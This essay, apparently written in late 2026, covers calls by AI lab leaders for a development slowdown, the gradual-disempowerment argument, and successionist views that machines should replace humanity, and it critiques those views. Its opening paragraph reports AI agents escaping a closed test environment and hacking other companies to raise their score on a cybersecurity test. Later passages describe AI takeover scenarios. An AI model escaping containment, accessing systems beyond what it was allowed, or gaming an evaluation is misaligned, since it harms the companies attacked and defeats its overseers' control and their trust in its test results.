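In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to call for restraint in their own work. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted these tools available in case a slowdown became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains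 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the July incident suggested that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside them with the same access as employees. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would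 try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

At the end of November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into an outline for legislation. It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

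How much this would slow a company depends on how fast it already moves. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model with the help of the last one, and can do nothing useful during the wait. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 240 days and slow the company by a quarter. If AI had shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle to 90 days. The rule would therefore slow development most during a runaway acceleration. In practice the slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

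#### Objections in Washington, Beijing and the industry

President Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry accused the companies of fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, which also quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The United States made a similar offer in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control but let the Americans keep their bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in another country's lead, which is also a weakness of Amodei's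 plan.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only big companies can afford. Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, although small models can be dangerous too. Karpf (2026) objects from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable but doubting that an industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning.

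Others think Amodei asks for too little, or that any stronger measure would do too much harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated as long as training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The objection will be stronger if training gets much cheaper.

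#### What had changed by December

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

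In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 6 December he said the world should aim for a "truly global, verifiable pause" if China took part, and that Beijing called for global regulation two days later. Amodei rated the chance of such a pause "very low", as International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports, but thought it worth trying for.

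### Which conditions for restraint AI meets

The attempt has some of what made Asilomar work. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and many of their researchers want limits. Both groups can also point to a recent accident, as opponents of nuclear power did. Embedded evaluators could give companies some of the assurance about one another that the Biological Weapons Convention never gave countries. Methods for countries to check on one another are much less developed.

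Maas found that past restraint was also easier when a technology took a long time to pay off and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Of these conditions, only public dislike seems to be growing for AI. Each new model earns money, several companies and two great powers are competing, and no public funder can stop the work by withdrawing a grant, as American agencies could have done in 1975.

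AI also has no obvious substitute for most of what its buyers want. Narrower tools might replace it in some uses, such as predicting protein shapes, but they will not satisfy a company that wants cheaper programmers or a general who wants faster planning. A lasting refusal is therefore unlikely, judging by the rule that fits most of the historical cases. Competitors would give up much less by accepting a delay of months or limits on particular uses. But even these are hard to maintain if a government believes that its rival will use the time to get ahead. President Trump gave that reason for refusing in the autumn of 2026.

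## Development that continues without benefiting humans

If governments are unlikely to give up AI permanently, it matters a great deal whether people will keep benefiting as it advances. In 1863, a young sheep farmer in New Zealand doubted that people would keep benefiting from machines, and researchers have since developed that doubt into an argument that others can test step by step.

### Butler's domesticated humans

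On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Its author, Samuel Butler, was a twenty-seven-year-old Englishman who later became a novelist. Butler applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines had developed much faster than animals evolve, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so human use selects machines much as natural selection selects animals. Inventors were also giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect has done for us.

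Butler concluded that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected people to live fairly well, because machines would treat them kindly while depending on them for food, repairs and above all the building of new machines. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

The letter is partly a joke, but the reason it gives for expecting kindness is serious, and that reason would no longer hold once machines could build and repair one another. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. The comparison with people is imperfect, because horses owned nothing, could not vote and could not see what was coming.

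Butler returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines because they feared the machines would supplant them. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the book in a 1951 talk and said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Butler imagined the machines as calm and contented. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom asked whether competition might instead produce successors that felt nothing or never enjoyed anything.

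He began by attacking a view he called Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has produced ever more complex and valuable forms of life, so it will continue to do so. One problem is that creatures can study their planet's history only if evolution has made them intelligent. If this happened on one planet in a million, the inhabitants of that planet would find the same rise from microbes to intelligent life as they would if it happened everywhere. We therefore cannot learn from our past how reliably evolution leads to anything valuable. Another problem is that even a real trend can stop when conditions change. The capacity for love or music may have spread because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, but it might not help in a different environment.

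Both of Bostrom's scenarios assume that minds can run as software that people can copy and edit. In one scenario, minds gradually outsource their own functions. A mind that has to keep accounts can buy a specialised program that does the job better. If such programs are also better at planning and negotiating, the minds that buy the most of them outcompete the rest. Eventually there may be only a network of efficient programs doing business with one another, none of them conscious. Nobody knows whether this could happen, because nobody knows which kinds of information processing are conscious. It could not happen if intelligent work always requires consciousness.

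In the other scenario, the surviving minds are conscious but have little to enjoy. Bostrom suspected that humour, dancing and art evolved partly as ways to show off abilities to mates and allies. An employer who could inspect a mind directly would not need such displays. Copying also makes the competition severe. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that employers could copy a good worker until wages fell to the cost of running one more copy. Suppose running a mind costs $10 a day. A mind that works 20 hours a day can survive on 50 cents an hour, but one that works 16 hours and spends the other four on music needs 62.5 cents. At a wage of 55 cents, the second mind cannot cover its running cost.

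In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared a society without conscious beings to a Disneyland without children. It would be full of technical marvels, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Development could continue indefinitely in such a society without benefiting humans.

Bostrom thought that individuals or single countries could not prevent these outcomes by refusing to take part, because they would lose ground to those who did. Taxes on efficient but joyless activity and subsidies for worthwhile lives would have to apply everywhere. He therefore proposed global coordination under a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. This would resemble using inspectors and penalties to control an arms race, but it would cover the whole world and be permanent. It would be dangerous because a bad world government would have no rival to replace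 it.

Whether such a remedy is needed depends on how strong competition is. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could afford, so evolution does not dictate how they live. Bostrom answered that humans are temporarily out of balance with evolution, which takes many generations to catch up. Evolution would catch up much sooner with minds that could copy themselves within minutes.

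### Six steps to gradual disempowerment

Nobody can yet run a human mind as software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that does not depend on it, or on any AI that plots to take power. It requires only AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
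2. People keep these institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The institutions affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
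6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The history of wages, armies and taxes supports the idea that people have gained from being indispensable. The argument's new claim is that this could end in every part of society at roughly the same time.

A company that keeps human workers loses business to one that has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages make up about 60 per cent of American income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people depend on wages to buy what the economy produces, and their spending influences what it produces next. Their wages and spending would both shrink if AI did the work. Companies would also let AI make investment and purchasing decisions, because it could make them faster.

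Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that a set of beliefs that harms the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have two or three. If AI systems wrote most stories, recommended most videos and provided much of people's company, a belief could spread widely without any human community having to live by it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that rejects much of the paper's argument, calls this "a great point".

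States depend on people to pay taxes, run the administration and use force. Officials and soldiers can leak documents or refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in Moscow sent commandos to take the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. A government whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would not face this risk.

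People would normally use one of these institutions to repair another, for example by electing a government that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder. Companies that have grown rich by automating can lobby against the protection. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has a reason to listen, and voters who get their news and advice from AI may come to see the change as natural. In their account, this can happen without anyone intending it, since each company and official can simply be trying to keep up.

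### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, but they may live better than before. Butler's domesticated humans are an example. In absolute disempowerment, people lose things they used to have, such as their freedom or enough to eat.

Suppose that output grows by 30 per cent a year for ten years, making it 13.8 times as large (1.3¹⁰). The growth rate is only for illustration, since world output now grows by about 3 per cent a year. If people's share of output falls by 20 per cent a year, their income still rises by 4 per cent a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If their share falls by 30 per cent a year, their income falls by 9 per cent a year (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91).

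| Yearly fall in people's share | Share after ten years, compared with the start | People's income after ten years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.8 times |
| 20% | 10.7% | 1.5 times |
| 23% | 7.3% | 1.0 times |
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.39 times |

People become 50% richer if the share falls by 20% a year, but lose more than half their income if it falls by 30% a year.

Rising prices can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, explained how in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks there might be a long, comfortable period in which people live in luxury apartments while a machine economy grows around them. That economy would eventually grow so large that land or energy became scarce, and people would have to bid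 against machines for it. If people's income has risen 1.5 times but food and land cost three times as much, they can buy only half as much of either, however cheap films and legal advice have become. Duvenaud said that using an acre to support a few families might come to look "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of artificial minds.

Some people would count the loss of human influence as a disaster even if people lived comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation, while allowing that disempowered people might remain numerous and prosperous. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Someone who judges progress by health and happiness alone might see little wrong with such a future while it lasted. But people without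 influence could not make it last, so even someone with that view has a reason to care who is in control.

### Whether an economy needs human customers

In principle, an economy can grow without making anything for people to consume. The common objection that companies need people to buy their products assumes otherwise. In a model of a growing economy that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937, everything left over after production is reinvested, and workers' food counts only as an input, like fuel for an engine. If robots replaced the workers, the food would be unnecessary too. If 100 robots made nothing for human customers but could maintain themselves and build 30 more robots a year, including mining and smelting the metal, growth at that rate would produce a total of nearly 1,400 robots after ten years.

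Someone still has to want the extra robots. Today, long chains of businesses that sell only to other businesses usually end with a person who wants a phone or a meal. They could instead end with a government that wants weapons, or an owner who wants a larger company than a rival's. In the early 1930s, the Soviet Union quickly built steelworks and tractor plants while millions of its peasants starved. It still needed workers, so it is only a partial precedent, but its output did not depend on most people having money to spend.

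Individual companies have little reason to keep their customers solvent. If a firm pays its workers an extra $1 million and they spend 1 per cent of it on the firm's own products, it gets back $10,000 in sales. Human demand could still slow automation. Most large companies sell to households or to businesses that supply them, and a sudden collapse in wages would hurt their sales long before governments or machines could buy enough to make up the loss. The resulting slump might give people time to act, but it would not by itself stop the economy from later growing without them.

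### What ownership protects

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument on the grounds that people who lose their wages can still keep their property. If AI systems own nothing, everything they earn belongs to their owners. If they did somehow earn wages, governments could tax those at more than half and give the money to people. According to the paper, there is also no clear reason why competition would push anyone to let machines own capital, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still collect the profit. The paper predicts that power will end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials.

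American figures so far fit this account. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share of income in businesses outside farming fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in 2025. Most of that fall came before 2013, when AI could do very little, and the share that workers lost went to owners, so people still received it. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth, so a general right to keep one's property hardly protects them.

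Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect even the rich forever. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous wealth it created. Kings who had once owned nearly everything became figureheads. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small share, and says only that they would be very vulnerable.

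The comparison with aristocrats fits some owners better than others. The aristocrats owned fields when the new money was in factories, whereas today's shareholders own many of the companies that build AI. Aristocrats whose land lay above coal or under a growing city did extremely well. People whose savings are a house, a small business or a pension from an employer that AI may ruin are more like the landowners who had only fields. An index fund that holds shares in every listed company spreads the risk but excludes any firm that stays private.

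#### The few people in charge

The notes also give reasons why the people at the very top might not lose power. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. The notes include a guess that, if AI faithfully does what its operators want, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

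The notes also include a best attempt at arguing the opposite view, a scenario in which even rich people can lose influence without anyone taking it from them. About twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that do not seek power but do not quite serve their users either. People who give these systems more freedom make more money, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI has a right to spend resources on its own projects. They also come to prefer AI that flatters them over AI that warns them. The minority who watch their systems closely start fewer companies and own a smaller share of the economy every year.

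In this case, AI would have to stay slightly out of line with human interests for years, even though millions of capable AI systems are available to help correct it. According to the notes, this state may be unstable, because AI that is close enough to human interests will help people improve it, while AI that is far enough from them will sabotage the work. That may be right, but the dispute matters less to most people than to the few at the top, because anyone without a job, savings or political influence depends on the goodwill of others, whether they are machines or billionaires.

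### The forecast of abundance

Mechanize's founders expect the same loss of jobs but think full automation will make most people vastly better off. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive, but they argue that wages are only one source of income and that a workforce of trillions of machines would produce far more than people do now. They consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult an average of more than $150,000 a year.

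The United States has about 267 million adults, so the payments would cost about $40 trillion. The federal government collected a little over $5 trillion in 2025, and ten times that would more than cover the cost. But about a third of federal revenue comes from payroll taxes, which fall on wages, as does much of the income tax. Corporation tax brings in less than a tenth. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax machines or their owners far more heavily than it does now. The payments would be affordable, but funding them would require winning a political fight over who pays.

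Barnett and colleagues give three kinds of historical evidence that people would share in the wealth from full automation. Children once worked on farms from the age of five, and when machines made families richer, society sent them to school instead. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 per cent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. In Qatar, migrants make up 94 per cent of the workforce, while Qatari citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues argue that in a fully automated world, machines would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and everyone would be supported as Qatari citizens are.

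Child labour is the weakest of these comparisons. When children stopped working, their parents still fed them because they loved them. Adults without work would need someone with money or power who cared about them in a similar way, or at least had a reason to support them.

The growth of social spending is better evidence. Much of the money goes to pensioners, whom few governments need as workers or soldiers, so people can benefit from a modern state without being useful to it. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to retire one day, whereas owners of robots would not expect to become poor and jobless. Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have less political power than people think, since progressive taxes and welfare programmes exist even though the rich would gain by abolishing them. That is a fair point about democracies in which most voters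 work, but we can't infer from it what would happen in a democracy where most did not.

The example of Qatar supports both sides. Its citizens live very well on wealth that others produce, but they have little say in how the emir governs, and in a 2024 referendum they approved abolishing elections to the legislative council. Their position is close to relative disempowerment with a high standard of living. The comparison also assumes that people would keep the citizens' position while machines took the migrants'. The migrants do nearly all the work and receive few of the benefits because the state belongs to the citizens and can deport anyone else. If machines ran the ministries and the police as well as the building sites, it would be less clear whether people or machines held that power.

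*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to give citizens jobs, subsidies and free health care. Equatorial Guinea would have been a better example. The differences among oil states suggest that a government that needs little from its people may still treat them well, but that they cannot count on it. The paper's advice to pass a tax on AI while governments depend on voters who work still makes sense.

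Duvenaud thinks that votes would lose much of their value. If most people lived on a basic income paid by the state, groups could gain mainly at each other's expense, like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping" over a fixed amount of food. He grants that the total need not be fixed, since people could campaign together for a larger basic income. Millions of people without jobs would also have time to block roads and lobby officials, and to keep order, governments might restrict their freedom. Wiblin pointed out some tension in this prediction, because people who can frighten a government into such restrictions can probably also win concessions from it.

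#### Longer lives

Besides financial gains, Barnett and colleagues expect AI to speed up medical research so much that it could cure chronic disease and reverse ageing. *The future of AI is already written* presents this as a reason to hurry. It is their strongest reason, because about 60 million people die every year, most of them from diseases of old age. If automation did lead to such cures, each year of delay could result in tens of millions of deaths.

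The promise of new cures is a weaker argument for full automation if the cures don't require it. AlphaFold has helped biologists without replacing them, and a country could automate drug research while leaving most other jobs alone. Cures also have to reach people. Someone who has lost any claim on what the economy produces might be unable to get treatment for cancer even after a cure exists, just as many children still die of malaria although doctors know how to treat it. However, automated research could make drugs extremely cheap, and cheap drugs are among the easiest benefits to give away.

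### Whether people would let it happen

The sociological objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that it portrays people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as when a company's growing power gives it more political influence, which increases its power further. He says they leave out the opposing feedback, in which people notice what is happening, become angry and organise. He thinks this makes their argument a form of technological determinism, because it treats society as passively receiving the effects of technology.

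Shared expectations can slow a technology down as well as speed it up. Jedlička argues that the belief that AI is about to transform society could cause an upheaval before any such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it might delay or prevent the technological one. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 fit this description fairly well, although so far they have led to promises more than to actual delay.

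Jedlička expects society to divide. People whose income depends on AI companies would defend the industry, while people who had lost work or independence would oppose it. Many of these opponents would be skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than nineteenth-century weavers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

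His historical examples show that resistance is likely, but its success varied. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced some 12,000 soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and they did not stop the machines. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. Farmers gave them up easily because they had gained little from them while labour was cheap. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts, at a time when studios could not make films without them.

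The screenwriters' success also fits the account of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect fewer and fewer strikers to be in that position. Differences between countries may not last either, because a country that protects its workers could come under pressure from others that do not. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth and peaceful slide and to expect that people who act early could change the outcome, but less reason to think that they would win if they waited. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in charge.

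*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the work can come later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will have better AI to help them. This would be sound advice if people kept their influence in the meantime, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, they would be losing it.

### Measurements and simulations

Researchers have begun to look for signs of lost influence in how people use AI today. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person comes away with a distorted picture of reality, makes a value judgement that is not really their own, or acts against their own values. Just following an AI's advice does not count. Severe disempowerment was a risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the risk was higher in conversations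 about relationships and other personal matters, and it grew over time. Users tended to rate conversations that carried a risk of disempowerment more highly than others.

That last finding matters most for the larger argument because a company that follows its customers' ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. However, the study measures the potential for harm in a transcript and cannot show what people did afterwards. It also concerns individuals who could stop using the AI, whereas it treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. It suggests only a possible link between the two, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

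Estimates of when people might lose control are projections. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that keep responding to the latest crisis and neglect slower dangers. Within 15 to 20 simulated years, human capacity to govern falls too low to recover. This takes 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest AI decisions and some attention is reserved for long-term problems. These results depend on Sahoo's equations, which assume a point of no return and losses that reinforce one another. Nobody has measured either in a real government. Duvenaud's estimate of a 70 to 80 per cent chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 is a personal judgement.

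The forecast of abundance is no better supported. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work, so neither side can cite one where people kept or lost their share. The most useful evidence would be a record of how much output people can direct or spend. National accounts will not provide this, because they assign a company's profits to the company and its value to its shareholders. They would still count the whole economy as human property even if AI managers reinvested all the profits and no shareholder could stop them. Duvenaud describes a project that aims to track human influence with an index.

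## Machine successors as beneficiaries

If machines replaced people entirely, any index of human influence would fall to zero. Some writers would still call that progress, provided the machines were good enough. They would widen the benefit claim to require that development improve someone's life, though not necessarily a human's.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls these people AI successionists and describes a New York symposium that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The symposium's organiser, Dan Faggella, wants a "worthy successor". According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life".

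Succession can mean that separate machines take over or that people turn themselves into digital beings. Torres thinks the term hides this distinction (*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres reports that Elon Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Many readers concluded that Musk wanted machines to replace people, though he did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

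### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture can pass from machine to machine. Moravec wrote without regret that our DNA would then be "out of a job" and the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1998) he called intelligent machines "children of our minds", which would learn our skills and share our goals and values.

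*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) describes a possible future in which, by about 2050, fully automated companies do the work and voters tax them to pay everyone a pension. The retirement age would fall towards birth. Engineers would build human law into the companies' software and make robots that enjoyed serving. Anyone who wanted to become something more powerful would have to leave Earth. In space, these former humans and some stray companies would repeatedly redesign themselves, and any that failed to keep up would probably be "eaten". Moravec thought being eaten might also become the usual fate of people who stayed on Earth too long.

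Moravec expected the strongest of the machine successors to be mostly decent, because a good reputation is valuable in a society of immortals. But a reputation for fair dealing is useful only with those who have something to trade, and by then people would have very little. Moravec also wrote that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter". If so, the machines would keep our values only as long as those values helped them compete.

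### Sutton on what will happen

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award, gave an argument for the inevitability of succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
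4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

Sutton's argument depends most on its fourth step, that the most intelligent beings gain power. Chimpanzees survive largely because people let them, which supports this step. But the cleverest people seldom run countries, since votes, property and armies count for more. Sutton could answer that differences between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. The first step describes current politics and could become false.

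Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. That does not follow, because being unable to prevent something is not by itself a reason to be proud of it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a leading AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule over people permanently. The employee thought nobody could now stop it, but added, "It's not my preferred outcome".

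Sutton was more careful with Patel. He accepted that some successions would be bad, and said it was "our choice" whether to celebrate the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them. He also gave two reasons for pride. Building a mind would complete people's attempt, over thousands of years, to understand their own, and it would begin an age in which minds design other minds, whereas parents produce children without understanding how they work. This contrast fits present AI badly, since engineers can't explain most of what goes on inside the neural networks they train.

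Sutton also said he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary.

### Hanson on unfamiliar descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI misunderstand their relation to it, because future AIs are "literally our descendants". He counts anything that shapes the behaviour of later generations as a gene, and says that for the last ten thousand years most of these genes have been cultural. AIs learn from us about laughter, friendship, law and music, and he expects them to pass much of this on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that hostility to AIs is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours creatures that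 help their descendants, even when those descendants are very strange.

This appeal to natural selection proves little about what people should do. Selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, but few people think that makes contraception wrong.

Hanson has a better argument in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. Human values have always changed along with technology, and he expects change to become more than fifty times as fast within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. Our human grandchildren might then be more powerful than we are and have values as alien to us as any machine's. Someone who accepts such descendants but dreads the machines has to explain why it matters what a mind is made of.

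*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* gives two answers that Hanson has to reject. AIs may be more likely than future humans to kill people and seize their property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. In a conversation that Lantz recounts in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the researcher Katja Grace suggests that people keep a stable core of values, such as happiness, because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answers that the ancients did not care much about happiness. That is a poor example, since Aristotle built his ethics on *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing. Even if Hanson is right that human values can drift anywhere, people might reasonably worry about both their human and their AI descendants.

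In answers that Econlib (2016) published, he scored possible futures from 0 to 10. He gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one with "ems", which are human minds copied into computers. He lowered the second score only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. He added that he was an expert on facts, not on values.

### The will of the universe

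The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more useful energy and disperses it, and treats life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing so. It concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be made of flesh.

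A reader's comment below the manifesto imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nitrogen. People are not obliged to further a process just because nature tends toward it. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast such a process must happen, since a log obeys the same laws whether it burns tonight or rots over decades.

Energy use is also a strange measure of worth. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 14 watts per kilogram. A one-kilogram kettle that draws 3,000 watts uses about 200 times as much per kilogram. The sun's total output is about twenty trillion times that of human industry, but nobody values it above a person for that reason. Intelligence is a more plausible measure, but people do not think that pain matters more when the person feeling it is more intelligent.

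Effective accelerationists have a stronger argument when they compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the sun goes round the earth. If every ancestral species had been able to prevent its successors, there would be no people. We are glad that our ancestors changed, but partly because we are here to enjoy the result. The comparison therefore supports a successor that can enjoy its existence. Verdon's manifesto predicts that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones. It offers no evidence for this, and in one of Bostrom's scenarios the unconscious minds win.

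### Shiller's argument from well-being

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the best moral case for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), and it doesn't depend on evolution or physics. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without ageing, cruelty or insatiable desires. He then appeals to the common view that it is wrong to make future lives much worse for a small gain of our own, as with global warming. Our choices also affect who will be born, so a worse future usually contains different people rather than the same people worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. Shiller thinks that if this is a reason not to lower future well-being, it is equally a reason to raise it.

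Land, energy and materials are limited, and machines might use them to live better lives than ours. Shiller concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be to let humanity end and give those resources to the machines. He rules out force. Instead, people would have fewer children over several generations, and the last people would have machines for company.

#### Whether machines would be conscious

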